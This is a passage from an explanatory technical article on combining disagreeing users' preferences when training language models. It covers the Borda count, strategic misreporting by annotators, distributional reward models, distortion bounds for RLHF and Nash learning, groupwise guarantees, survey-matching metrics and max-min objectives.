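Other rules would give blue. Maura-Rivero and colleagues propose one that chooses at random when there is no clear winner. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof by Hollender and Kraiczy that reweighting the Bradley–Terry loss can make its results match unanimous preferences, and also majority verdicts when those form a consistent ranking.

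### Is the compromise a mistake?

Red could be the right answer. Nobody ranks it last, while two people in five rank blue last. If everyone values their first, second and third choices at 1, 0.5 and 0, red has an average utility of 0.7 and blue 0.6. If the three blue supporters value red at only 0.1, red's average falls to 0.46 and blue is better. The rankings are the same in both cases, so the comparisons aren't enough to determine whether the Borda winner, red, is better than the majority's choice, blue.

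Halpern and colleagues give the usual defence of Borda, that it favours broadly acceptable options over ones that a narrow majority likes and everyone else strongly dislikes. This seems a reasonable aim for a chat assistant that must give everyone the same answer. They also give the classic objection, that the rule can favour bland answers over distinctive ones. Shirali and colleagues illustrate this objection with summaries. One type of user values a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. A second type has the reverse preferences, and a third values medium at 1 and the others at 0. Long and short summaries both have a higher average value (1.33) than medium ones (1), but medium has the highest Borda count. Medium wins only 50.3% of its comparisons, but strong optimisation can magnify this tiny margin.

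The theory is much clearer than the evidence on how often any of this matters in practice. The closest evidence comes from 1,519 questions in Pew Research Center surveys. Shirali and colleagues estimated how much political groups valued each possible answer, then tested whether changing how often each answer appears in comparisons could change the Borda order. It could change the order for 306 questions (20%) and the top answer for 136 (9%). For half of the 306, a moderate change was enough, such as moving 23% of the sampling probability from some answers to others.

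On one question about how likely people were to consider buying an electric car, the Borda count ranked a middling answer first, while the average reward was highest for "not at all likely". These figures suggest the problem is neither universal nor rare. But they come from survey options rather than chatbot answers, the values are from a model of how groups choose, and the 20% measures sensitivity to the mix of answers rather than how often Borda and average utility disagree.

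### The incentive to misreport

Under the Borda rule, people can sometimes get a better result by lying. In the colour example, suppose two of the three blue supporters still rank blue first but falsely say that they prefer green to red. Red loses two points and green gains two, so blue now wins with 6 points to red's 5 and green's 4.

The same tactic works in the aid example with four general answers, where including the aid information beat omitting it by 0.84 to 0.80. High-income users could claim to prefer all four general answers to the aid information. Each user who does so lowers the count for including it without changing the count for omitting it, so omitting it wins once just over 5% of all users take part. Six of the 115 HH annotators would have been enough if all had made the same number of comparisons.

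Replacing Borda with another voting rule doesn't remove the incentive to misreport. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that if a rule turns rankings into a single winner, and at least three options could win, then a voter can sometimes gain by misreporting unless one person dictates the result. An and Du (2026) warn in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that contributors who understand how a system combines their labels can influence what it learns.

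A paid annotator who judges random pairs has little reason to do this, and would need some idea of what others prefer. The risk seems greater when a company trains on feedback from its own users, because an organised group may care about the outcome and can submit many votes.

### Fitting a distribution of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning (DPL) as a way to detect hidden context. Instead of a single score, the model gives each option a distribution of scores, meant to show how its value varies across contexts. In one version, the distribution is normal with mean μ and standard deviation s, and the probability that people prefer a to b is

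Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(s(a)² + s(b)²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Training adjusts the means and standard deviations to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If the means differ by 1, the model predicts that a wins 92% of the time when both standard deviations are 0.5, but only 64% when both are 2. A second version, the categorical one, spreads probability over ten evenly spaced scores.

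The share of variation in value that the options themselves explain is

r² = variance of the means / (variance of the means + average variance within options).

A low r² suggests that the preferences depend heavily on hidden context. More data won't necessarily raise it, because the spread comes from disagreement rather than from uncertainty due to a small sample.

A single score can hide disagreement between users, as a synthetic test shows. The options are numbers from 0 to 1. An option x below 0.8 is worth x to everyone, while one above 0.8 is worth 2x to half the users and nothing to the other half. The average value of every option is therefore x, but the option with the highest average, x = 1, has a Borda count of 0.55, the same as x = 0.45. The scores from ordinary preference learning closely followed the Borda count. Distributional preference learning (DPL) gave wide distributions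 to the options above 0.8, correctly identifying them as the ones users disagree about.

The main test used HH, whose annotators judged some pairs of answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. With the normal version, r² was 0.89 on the helpfulness labels and 0.77 on the harmlessness labels, but only 0.53 on the two combined. With the categorical version, it was 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41, respectively. Combining the labels lowered r² in both versions, but the levels differ so much that comparing r² between versions is not very informative.

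The researchers also tested whether DPL could make a reward model less vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get harmful answers from a chatbot. They used 187 pairs of answers, one safe and one harmful. The risk-averse versions in the table score each answer by the first percentile of its distribution instead of its mean.

| Reward model | Labels used in training | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
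|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal DPL | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal DPL, risk-averse | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical DPL | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical DPL, risk-averse | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The gain comes entirely from risk aversion, since DPL without it did worse than the standard model. A harmful answer that follows instructions scores well on helpfulness and badly on harmlessness, so its score distribution is wide and has a low first percentile.

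In the original data, the prompts usually revealed the objective, because harmful requests came with harmlessness labels. The experiment made the hidden context stronger by having GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data for the opposite objective. The fall in r² therefore shows that DPL can detect a large artificial conflict, but not how well it would detect ordinary disagreement between users. The impossibility result also applies to DPL. Its means need not equal average utilities, because the two populations with an even split would still produce identical data.

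### Knowing who made each choice

Since the obstacle is anonymity, Shirali and colleagues ask how much information about annotators is needed to remove it. They study direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO treats the difference in log-probability between two answers, relative to the reference model, as their difference in reward, so it too follows the Borda count.

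The error comes from applying the logistic function to an average. The data give the average of σ(d) over users, where d is a user's difference in value between two answers. Standard fitting treats this as σ of the average difference, D. A better approximation is

average of σ(d) ≈ σ(D) + ½ σ″(D) × variance of d,

where σ″ is the second derivative of σ. In the aid example at β = 2, the true share of choices for including the information is 0.532. Using the average difference alone gives 0.550, and the correction brings this down to 0.542. At β = 10, however, the corrected figure is 0.004 when the true share is 0.415. The correction works for mild disagreement but can fail badly when users disagree strongly.

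Two labels from the same person can reveal the variance of d, but anonymous data can't, at least with the standard kinds of estimator. Suppose single choices between a and b split evenly. If everyone is indifferent, a person asked twice will pick a both times 25% of the time. If half the users always pick a and half always pick b, that will happen 50% of the time. In practice, developers can link two different comparisons by the same person and train a model to predict how choices go together, so nobody has to judge the same pair twice.

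With more information, the average can be learned exactly. Suppose one representative of every user type judges each pair, and all of them choose by the Bradley–Terry rule. The odds that they unanimously prefer a, as opposed to unanimously preferring b, are

exp(number of types × average difference in value).

Training only on unanimous pairs therefore recovers the average. If the aid users are five equally common types, four of them with the high-income values, then at β = 10, 99.3% of unanimous verdicts favour including the information, although only 42% of individual choices do. But the five agree only about once in 190 trials, so nearly all the data are discarded. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, any direct method of this kind that learns the correct policy must discard every pair on which the types disagree. They suggest training a reward model for each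 type and averaging the scores, which uses all the data but takes more computation.

One test of the unanimity method used HH prompts and three simulated types of user, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. The reward model's agreement with the true average reward rose from 89.6% to 93.9%, and the DPO policy's rose from 67.4% to 71.7%. The test obtained enough unanimous labels by resampling the simulated users' choices for each pair until all three agreed, which would be much more expensive with real annotators.

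### The sign estimator

*The Sign Estimator* works with anonymous comparisons but makes an assumption about how users differ. The estimator is designed to maximize pairwise accuracy on the recorded choices instead of minimizing log loss. The most accurate model follows the majority on each pair, as far as one ranking can. In the colour example, that model would rank blue first.

The paper attributes the weakness of standard fitting to how it weights users. When utilities are linear in an answer's features and feature differences are normally distributed, standard fitting weights each user by the average variance of their choices. On a single pair, that variance is 0.25 for someone who chooses 50:50 and 0.0099 for someone who chooses 99:1, so users with firm preferences have much less influence.

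The sign estimator relies on the assumption that users' preferences are symmetric around the average. For every user who favours a over b by some amount more than average, another favours it by the same amount less than average. If a and b have equal average utility, these deviations cancel and choices split evenly. Raising the average utility of a raises everyone's chance of picking it, so a majority picks a exactly when a has the higher average. Under this assumption, the paper proves that the estimator recovers the order of average utilities. For linear utilities, with some further conditions, its error shrinks in inverse proportion to the cube root of the number of comparisons, so halving the error takes about eight times as much data.

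The researchers simulated 200 real people by giving GPT-4o-mini their survey answers and having it estimate how likely each person was to prefer one chatbot answer to another, over 43,834 pairs. They fitted a utility function to each simulated person and treated the average of these functions as the truth. The angle between the learned and true directions of utility fell from 63° with standard fitting to 41° with the sign estimator, and disagreement with the average preference over pairs fell from about 12% to 8%. These improvements occurred even though the simulated people didn't satisfy the symmetry assumption. The sign estimator also did better than a method that used annotators' identities to sort them into two, three or five groups. But one language model simulated all 200 people, and real users' preferences may vary more, or less symmetrically.

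The sign estimator can't help in the aid example. With only two options, it picks whichever users chose more often, as standard fitting does. Symmetry fails in this example because a few users care much more than the rest. A developer who suspects a case like this needs information about how much each group stands to gain or lose, which the sign estimator doesn't collect.

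## How far can the result fall short of the best average?

In the aid example, including the information gives users an average utility of 0.6 and omitting it gives 0.5. A method that omits it falls short of the best average by a factor of 0.6/0.5, or 1.2. Some loss of this kind is unavoidable, because anonymous comparisons don't always reveal which option has the higher average. Distortion is the largest such factor over all possible populations of users:

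distortion = max over populations of (best achievable average utility / average utility the method achieves).

A method with a distortion of 1 always achieves the best possible average, while one with a distortion of 5 can end up with only a fifth of it.

The idea comes from voting theory. *The distortion of cardinal preferences in voting* (Procaccia and Rosenschein, 2006) considers voters who have an exact utility for each candidate but submit only a ranking. Suppose 51% of voters value candidate A at 0.01 and B at 0, while the other 49% value B at 1 and A at 0. Majority rule elects A, whose average utility is 0.0051. B's average is 0.49, about 96 times as high, and the ratio grows without limit as the majority's utility for A approaches zero.

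Researchers usually rule out such extreme cases by putting all voters' utilities on a common scale, but distortion can still be large. With m candidates, every deterministic rule has a distortion of at least order m², and Borda's is infinite. Randomized rules can do better, but their distortion is still at least order √m.

### Random choices reveal strength of preference

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) applies distortion to the training of language models. In its model, each user's utility for each option lies between 0 and 1, and each user chooses by the Bradley–Terry rule applied to their own utilities. The parameter β is the same for everyone, and a higher β makes choices less random. A user offered an option worth 1 and an option worth 0 picks the better one 88% of the time when β is 2 and 99.995% of the time when β is 10. The model assumes that different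 users' utilities are comparable and that everyone chooses equally carefully, and both assumptions are doubtful.

As in the aid example, this randomness gives weak preferences less influence. In the election above, with β = 10, A's supporters pick A only 52.5% of the time, while B's supporters almost always pick B. A then wins 27% of the comparisons, so B, the better candidate, wins the election. With β = 1,000, A's supporters are nearly certain to pick A, and A wins 51% again. This is why the bounds on distortion get worse as β increases.

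### A limit for every method

Gölz and colleagues prove that, if each user gives one comparison and there are enough options, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β).

The bound is 1.31 for β = 2 and 5.00 for β = 10, and it is close to β/2 for large β. It holds even with unlimited comparisons.

The proof constructs a population whose choices reveal nothing. Here is a version with β = 10, where all the options but one are alike.

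| | Share of users | Value of the special option | Value of each other option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority | 4.8% | 1 | 0 |
| Majority | 95.2% | 0 | 0.01 |
| Average | | 0.048 | 0.0095 |

The special option is five times as good as the others on average, but users' choices split 50:50 between the options in every pair. Each minority user cares 100 times as much as a majority user, but their choice probability is only 20 times as far from one half (0.5 away, against 0.025). There are 20 majority users for each minority user, so the two groups cancel out. A method given only these even splits can't identify the special option and has to guess. With 100 options, a random guess is worth 0.0099 on average, and the best option is worth 4.8 times as much.

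If each user makes several comparisons, a method could detect that the same few people keep picking the same option. The bound still applies to any method that chooses a Condorcet loser (an option that loses every pairwise contest) with probability at most 1/m, where m is the number of options. To prove this, Gölz and colleagues change the population slightly so that the special option narrowly loses all its contests. Borda and most other respected voting rules avoid Condorcet losers, so the bound covers them.

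### Maximal lotteries

The voting rule that achieves this bound, maximal lotteries, chooses an option at random with carefully set probabilities. Maura-Rivero and colleagues propose it for cases without a clear winner.

Suppose 30% of users rank three answers in the order A, B, C, 40% in the order B, C, A, and 30% in the order C, A, B. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that nobody makes mistakes. We first calculate the margin for each pair, which is the share of users who prefer one answer minus the share who prefer the other.

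| Margin of row over column | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| B | −0.2 | 0 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0 |

The second step treats the table as a game. Two players each name an answer without seeing the other's choice, and each scores the margin of their own answer over the other's. A player who always names A loses to C, one who always names B loses to A, and one who always names C loses to B. The safe strategy is to mix the three answers so that no reply has an advantage. If a, b and c are the probabilities of naming A, B and C, this requires

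- 0.4c = 0.2b, so that replying with A gains nothing;
- 0.2a = 0.4c, so that replying with B gains nothing;
- 0.4b = 0.4a, so that replying with C gains nothing.

The solution is to name A 40% of the time, B 40% and C 20%. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither player can gain by switching strategies. The rule then gives users each answer with these probabilities.

Borda, by contrast, always chooses B, whose count is 0.55, against 0.50 for C and 0.45 for A, although 60% of users prefer A to B. When one option beats all the others, maximal lotteries always choose it, so blue wins in the colour example. With only two options, they choose whichever wins more comparisons, so they omit the aid information at β = 10, as standard fitting does.

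Nash learning from human feedback, introduced by Munos and colleagues, applies the same game to language models. It works with the margin between each pair of answers, not a single score for each answer. The two players are policies π₁ and π₂, and training looks for an equilibrium, often by having a model play against itself. The first player tries to maximise

average margin − λ × KL(π₁ ‖ π_ref) + λ × KL(π₂ ‖ π_ref),

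and the second tries to minimise it, so each player pays for moving away from the reference model. Gölz and colleagues mostly analyse a version with a fixed limit on the KL divergence, and prove that the two versions are equivalent.

### Two straight lines

The proof that Nash learning achieves the best possible distortion is short. Average utility is hard to recover because the logistic curve, which turns utility differences into choice probabilities, isn't straight. But for differences from 0 to 1, the curve lies between two straight lines. The upper line has slope S = β/4, the curve's slope at zero, where it is steepest. The lower line has slope s = σ(β) − ½, the curve's average slope from 0 to 1, where σ is the logistic function. For β = 10, S is 2.5 and s is 0.49995.

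For any user and any two options x and y,

P(x over y) − ½ ≤ S × u(x) − s × u(y).

If the user prefers x, the curve lies below the steep line, so the left side is at most S × (u(x) − u(y)). If the user prefers y, the curve lies below the shallow line, so the left side is at most s × (u(x) − u(y)). Both bounds are at most S × u(x) − s × u(y), because utilities aren't negative and S is at least as large as s.

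The right side contains no curve, so it can be averaged over users simply by replacing each utility with its average. Now let x come from the Nash policy and y from the policy with the highest average utility. The Nash policy wins at least half its comparisons against any permitted rival, including this one, so the left side is at least zero on average. Therefore

0 ≤ S × average utility of Nash policy − s × best average utility,

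and the best average is at most S/s times what the Nash policy achieves. S/s is exactly the formula for the lower bound.

The argument holds for any reference model, KL limit and choice of pairs to compare, as long as every pair has some chance of appearing. It requires the policy to win at least as often as it loses against the best policy, and an equilibrium guarantees this.

### What RLHF guarantees

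RLHF offers a weaker guarantee. Without a KL limit, it chooses the option with the highest Borda count, which can lose a direct contest with the best option. The Borda winner is only guaranteed to do at least as well against a typical option as the best option does, and to win at least half its comparisons overall. Gölz and colleagues therefore have to use the straight lines twice, once to compare the Borda winner and the best option with a typical option, and once to bound how good the typical option is, which squares the factor. They also construct populations in which Borda does worse than Nash learning ever can. The table gives their formulas for three values of β.

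| β | Chance of picking an option worth 1 over one worth 0 | Distortion of Nash learning | Distortion of RLHF is at least | Distortion of RLHF is at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.45 | 1.72 |
| 4.6 (ln 99) | 99% | 2.34 | 3.15 | 5.50 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 8.03 | 25.0 |

As β increases, the lower bound for RLHF approaches β and the upper bound grows as β². Direct preference optimisation has the same distortion as RLHF in this model.

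These bounds also apply to leaderboards, such as Chatbot Arena, that fit one Bradley–Terry model to users' votes between chatbots. The top-ranked chatbot could give users much less utility on average than another on the list. Gölz and colleagues also show that RLHF's distortion can be unlimited for any β if the two options in a pair aren't drawn independently. This worries them because Chatbot Arena deliberately shows new and highly ranked models more often.

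### When the policy must stay close to a reference model

Gölz and colleagues prove that a KL limit can make RLHF's distortion grow exponentially in β, even when the options in each pair are drawn independently. Their proof uses three answers, and the following figures are for β = 10.

| Answer | Value to 99.9% of users | Value to 0.1% of users | Average utility | Share of comparisons won against c |
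|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.1 | 0 | 0.0999 | 0.062% |
| b | 0 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.105% |
| c | 1 | 0 | 0.999 | |

Suppose c appears 22,000 times as often in the comparison data as a or b. The reward model's scores for a and b then depend almost entirely on their comparisons with c. Both almost always lose, but b loses slightly less often because it has a few devoted supporters, so it gets a higher score than a. This does no harm if the assistant can give c, which has the highest score of all. But suppose the reference model gives a and b equally often and almost never gives c, and the KL limit is ln 2, just enough to move all the probability to a or to b. RLHF then moves it to b, even though a's average utility is 100 times b's. Nash learning chooses a, because it compares a and b directly and a wins 73% of the time.

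Gölz and colleagues note that many copies of c, each shown as often as a and b, would have the same effect, so the data needn't show any one answer 22,000 times as often as another. It is harder to meet the condition that c be very rare under the reference model. If the reference model gave c just once in a million answers, the same KL limit would let RLHF raise c's share to about 6%. Since c is worth nearly 1 to almost everyone, RLHF's average utility would rise to about 0.09. The best possible average is 0.13, so the gap would shrink from a factor of 100 to about 1.4.

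### The reply in defence of RLHF

*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) argues that the exponential loss comes from this kind of mismatch and isn't a fundamental property of RLHF. Haghtalab co-wrote both papers. The new paper analyzes RLHF with one change, reward clipping, which caps the fitted scores at a set limit before the language model is trained on them.

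The measure of mismatch, B, is an upper bound on the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's probability in the comparison data to its probability under the reference model. For a representative range of KL penalties, the distortion of RLHF with clipping is of order βB, ignoring logarithmic factors. This is both an upper and a lower bound, so some loss from mismatch is unavoidable. But B grows slowly with the ratio because it is on a logarithmic scale. If an answer is 1,000 times as common in the data as under the reference model, the logarithm is 6.9, and if it is a million times as common, the logarithm is 13.8. Under this bound, the loss can be exponential in β only if B is too, which would require an enormous mismatch.

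If the comparison data come from the reference model itself, distortion is of order β. This is the best possible up to a constant factor, and it settles a case that Gölz and colleagues had left open. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) states the result for β of at least 1 and unlimited comparisons, with both answers in each pair drawn independently from the reference model. The result therefore doesn't cover a leaderboard that chooses its pairs selectively. It also doesn't show that RLHF matches the exact factor for Nash learning.

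The reply makes RLHF look much safer for a developer who collects comparisons between the current model's own answers. A developer who reuses an existing dataset can't assume that B is small, but the loss should still be moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. Nash learning still has the advantage that its guarantee doesn't depend on the mismatch.

### A guarantee for each group

All these guarantees concern the average over the whole population, so a policy can satisfy them and still serve some group badly. Brodkey and colleagues ask for the same guarantee within every group on a list fixed in advance. They compare each group's average utility with the highest average that any single lottery over answers could give that group.

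A developer can handle separate groups easily by running Nash learning once for each. Overlapping groups are harder because someone who is both young and a parent can receive only one lottery. With ten groups, treating every combination as a separate population would mean up to 1,024 populations, most of them with little data.

Their algorithm, groupwise learning from human feedback, instead keeps one lottery and one weight for each group. When a user arrives, it mixes the lotteries of all the user's groups, giving more influence to groups with higher weights. The user then compares two answers, and the algorithm makes the winner more likely and the loser less likely in each of those groups' lotteries. It increases a group's weight if that group's lottery seems to do better than the mixture. The final policy averages the mixtures from all rounds.

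With enough data, the distortion within every group is at most (β/2)(1 + e^−β)/(1 − e^−β), the same bound Nash learning achieves for the whole population. The amount of data needed grows only logarithmically with the number of groups, but it depends heavily on the size of the smallest group. Reaching the same accuracy for a group with 1% of the users takes about 100 times as many comparisons in total as for the whole population.

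The guarantee improves if members of a group agree. When they share a favourite answer, and the KL limit allows the policy to give it every time, distortion within the group approaches 1. In the aid example, an assistant that knew each user's income group could omit the information for high-income users and include it for the others. Average utility would be 0.68, compared with 0.60 for the best single answer. The ratio for the whole population would then be below 1, because the benchmark is still one lottery for everyone. If knowing a person's group gives no information about their preferences, no method can guarantee more than the original bound.

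### Distortion on real ratings

Measuring distortion directly requires knowing users' utilities. Brodkey and colleagues approximated them with 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, rescaled from 0 to 1. They simulated one comparison per person from the ratings, trained on those comparisons, and evaluated the results on the ratings of people left out of training. The six groups were everyone together and overlapping groups defined by age, coffee expertise, gender, having children, and working from home.

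In a second study, the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 played sixteen characters who differed in traits such as age and education, and rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" in those roles. The table shows the distortion for the worst-served group, averaged over many runs. When β is unlimited, choices always follow the ratings, except when ratings are tied.

| Method | Coffee, β = 4 | Coffee, β unlimited | Sky answers, β = 4 | Sky answers, β unlimited |
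|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groupwise learning | 1.09 | 1.08 | 1.06 | 1.07 |
| Same algorithm, one lottery for everyone | 1.23 | 1.25 | 1.32 | 1.35 |
| Nash learning | 1.27 | 1.28 | 1.32 | 1.36 |
| Equal chance of each option | 1.12 | 1.12 | 1.74 | 1.74 |

Groupwise learning did best in both studies. For coffee, the two methods that learned one lottery for everyone served the worst-off group less well than random choice did. They raised the average for the population but lowered it for several groups. Random choice did badly on the sky answers partly because two of the six answers were factually wrong.

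The measured losses are far below the theoretical bounds. The bound is 2.07 for β = 4, and there is none for unlimited β, yet the results hardly changed between the two. The whole population counted as one of the coffee groups, so Nash learning's distortion for it can't have averaged more than 1.28.

The experiments were not a severe test, though. The populations that produce the worst ratios need many options, and these studies had four and six. A KL limit of 0.5 also kept every lottery, including the benchmark, from giving any one coffee a probability above about 73%, which narrowed the gap between good and bad choices. The researchers chose the coffee groups by judgement after looking at part of the data. The sky ratings came from one language model, so they provide little evidence about real disagreement. Neither study involved training a language model.

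The value of β for real users is also uncertain. Gölz and colleagues illustrate with a value of about 4.6, which assumes that people pick the worst possible option over the best one in 1% of comparisons. They call the resulting distortion of 2.34 quite reasonable for a worst case. The distortion would be higher if people were more consistent, and the figure means little if some users are much more careful than others.

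The ratio can be high even when the loss of utility is small. In the population with the special option, the ratio is 5 but the loss is only about 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, because nearly everyone cares very little about any of the options. If the majority valued the other options at 0.2 instead of 0.01, and the minority grew to 43% so that people still split evenly on every pair, the ratio would fall to 3.8 but the loss would rise to 0.32. The ratio also depends on where zero is. Adding 1 to every value in the aid example changes no one's choices and leaves the loss at 0.1, but reduces the ratio from 1.2 to 1.07. A developer who can estimate utilities should therefore report the loss as well as the ratio.

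## What can replace a single average over users?

Distortion takes the best average as its benchmark, but a developer may not want to maximise an average. In the aid example, including the grant information gives the highest average, but only the 20% of users who need it prefer to have it (1.0 with it, 0.1 without). The other 80% would rather omit it (0.5 with it, 0.6 without). Researchers have instead proposed reproducing the spread of opinion, protecting the worst-off group, keeping several models, and changing the voting rule.

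### Matching the spread of opinion

A model can match a population by giving each answer as often as people would give it. The developer then minimises the distance between the people's probability distribution over answers, p, and the model's, q.

The Wasserstein distance, from the theory of optimal transport, treats the two distributions as piles of earth. It is the least work needed to turn one pile into the other, where work is the amount moved times the distance it moves. On a scale with K ordered points, it is

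W = Σ |P(k) − Q(k)| / (K − 1),

where P(k) and Q(k) are the shares of people's and the model's answers at point k or below. Dividing by K − 1 keeps the result between 0 and 1.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares both distributions with their midpoint, m = (p + q)/2:

JSD = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m).

The Jensen–Shannon divergence runs from 0 to 1 with logarithms to base 2, and its square root, the Jensen–Shannon distance, is a metric. Unlike the KL divergence, it is symmetric and stays finite when the model never gives an answer that some people give. It ignores the order of the answers, so it can rank models' closeness to people differently from a distance that takes order into account.

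| | People | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly agree | 50% | 0% | 30% |
| Agree | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Neither | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Disagree | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Strongly disagree | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| Wasserstein distance from people | | 0.125 | 0.20 |
| Jensen–Shannon distance from people | | 0.56 | 0.34 |

Turning the people's answers into model A's means moving half of them by one step, so the Wasserstein distance is 0.5/4. Turning them into model B's means moving a fifth of them by four steps, so the distance is 0.8/4. Model A is closer on Wasserstein distance, but model B is closer on Jensen–Shannon distance because more of its answers overlap with the people's. If the 20% of model B's answers that are "strongly disagree" were "neither" instead, its Wasserstein distance would halve and its Jensen–Shannon distance wouldn't change.

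Wasserstein therefore seems the better choice for ordered answers, and *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) uses it for this reason. Elle uses it for ordered answers and Jensen–Shannon for unordered ones. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) averages the two distances with equal weight. In the example, that average favours model B, 0.27 against 0.34, mostly because the Jensen–Shannon distances are larger than the Wasserstein distances.

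### Tests against surveys

To compare a language model with a survey, a researcher needs a distribution of answers from each. *Mind the Gap* (2026), which covers public opinion in Asia, weights the survey respondents to make the sample more representative, then compares their answers with the probabilities the model gives to each answer. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) also has models state what percentage of a group would give each answer. Estimating these percentages and answering in the same proportions are different skills, since a model could correctly state that a country is evenly divided and still give the same answer every time.

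Whether a model seems close to people can depend on the distance measure. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts in Security* (2026) found that models looked close to human respondents on Jensen–Shannon divergence, but that most fitted poorly on a chi-square measure. The models gave too much probability to rare answers, which raises chi-square sharply because it divides each squared gap by the expected share. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and 1% of people choose the first while the model chooses it 10% of the time. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.03, but the chi-square value is 0.82, which lowers the paper's fit score, 1/(1 + χ²), from a perfect 1 to 0.55.

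A model's distance from people also needs a benchmark, because two samples of people differ from each other. *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025) compares how people and models label speeches, a task that depends more on interpretation than opinion. The Jensen–Shannon divergence from people's labels was 0.47 for GPT-5, 0.35 for another set of people, and 0.69 for a randomised baseline. GPT-5 was therefore about a third of the way from human disagreement to random labelling. A pooled group of models was closer to people, at 0.39.

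Small samples make this worse. If a group is evenly split on a yes-or-no question, a sample of 15 people will miss the true split by about 0.10 on average, and a sample of 350 by about 0.02. A perfect model would therefore seem to fit the smaller group badly. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* accounts for sampling error among respondents by resampling them 1,000 times to get a margin of error. But it treats the model's distribution, estimated from 100 queries, as exact. If the model were evenly split, 100 answers would be off by about 0.04 on average.

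### Training a reward model on a distribution

*Aligning Crowd Feedback via Distributional Preference Reward modelling* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses optimal transport to train a reward model. The model predicts what share of people would put an answer in each of six categories, which range from helpful and harmless (value 1) to unhelpful and harmful (value −3). Optimal transport weights each shift of probability between two categories by the difference in their values.

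Suppose 90% of people find an answer helpful and harmless, and 10% find it moderately helpful and harmless (worth 0.5). One model predicts that the 10% find it unhelpful but harmless (worth −1), and another predicts the worst category for them. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for predicting categories, is the same for both errors, while the transport loss is 0.15 for the first and 0.35 for the second. However, helpful but harmful answers are also worth −1, so the transport loss doesn't penalize a model for confusing them with unhelpful but harmless ones.

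The researchers trained Llama 2 7B with several reward models and had people pick the best of five answers to prompts from a new dataset. The version trained with the transport loss won 29.7% of the time, and one trained with a related Wasserstein loss won 21.9%. The version that predicted the same categories with cross-entropy won 17.8%, hardly more than the 17.0% for a Bradley–Terry reward model. So predicting a distribution seems to have helped little without a suitable loss. The researchers had no real crowd data, so the training data came from a commercial language model playing different people.

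The method also loses disagreement when it trains the language model, because Li and colleagues average the six values, weighted by the predicted shares. An answer scores −1 if everyone finds it unhelpful but harmless, and also if half the people find it helpful and harmless while the other half find it unhelpful and harmful. Their theorem is that maximising this reward brings opinion closer to the ideal in which everyone finds the answer helpful and harmless. This follows because the transport distance to that ideal is 1 minus the average reward.

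### Does answering in the right proportions satisfy anyone?

A model whose answers do reproduce the spread of preferences may still satisfy few users. If people are split 80–20 between two answers, answering at random in those proportions gives users the answer they prefer only 68% of the time on average, while always giving the majority's answer satisfies 80% of them. In the aid example, the chatbot would include the information 20% of the time, regardless of who asked. Four students in five would still miss it, and average utility would be 0.52.

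Some tasks, such as forecasting a survey or suggesting varied ideas for a story, require a spread of answers. For advice, an assistant can show the main answers side by side instead of choosing one at random. This takes the user a little longer to read, but the advice they get doesn't depend on chance.

### Protecting the worst-off group

The max-min objective judges a policy by its value to the group it serves worst. If J_g(π) is the average value of policy π's answers to group g, the aim is to find

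max over π of the minimum over g of J_g(π).

*MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) applies this to language models and tests it on GPT-2 and the larger Tulu2-7B. According to *MPO* (2025), the method fits several reward models that capture different preferences, then trains one language model to raise whichever reward is lowest. A weighted average of the rewards is smallest when all the weight is on the lowest one, so the lowest reward equals the smallest weighted average. A developer can therefore alternate between improving the language model for the current weights and shifting weight towards the groups whose rewards are low.

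If the chatbot must either always include or always omit the aid information, the max-min choice is to include it, since the worst-off group then gets 0.5 instead of 0.1. The result changes if the chatbot can choose at random. When it includes the information with probability x, high-income users get 0.6 − 0.1x and students get 0.1 + 0.9x. The lower of these is highest at x = 0.5, where both are 0.55. Compared with always including the information, each student loses 0.45 and each high-income user gains 0.05. This is better under max-min because the high-income users were worse off in absolute terms, but it is hard to justify comparing the two groups' levels from ratings of chatbot answers.

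The max-min result depends heavily on how the developer groups users. If the developer divides users by age and every age group has the same mix of incomes, every group gets 0.60 when the chatbot includes the information and 0.50 when it doesn't. Max-min then always includes the information, and the calculation no longer reflects the conflict between income groups. Splitting a group into identical parts doesn't affect max-min because the minimum stays the same, but it can change the result when groups have equal weights.

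Group size has no effect on max-min either, which protects small minorities but also gives them great power. Suppose 1% of users value the answer at 0 with the information and 0.2 without it. Max-min then includes the information only 9% of the time. This raises the value for the 1% from 0.10 to 0.18 but lowers it for the students from 0.55 to 0.18.

Noise in the data can produce the same effect. If ten groups are equally well served and each estimate has a typical error of 0.1, the lowest estimate will be about 0.15 too low on average. Training then favours a group that may not need it, most likely a small one with few ratings.

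### Floors instead of a minimum

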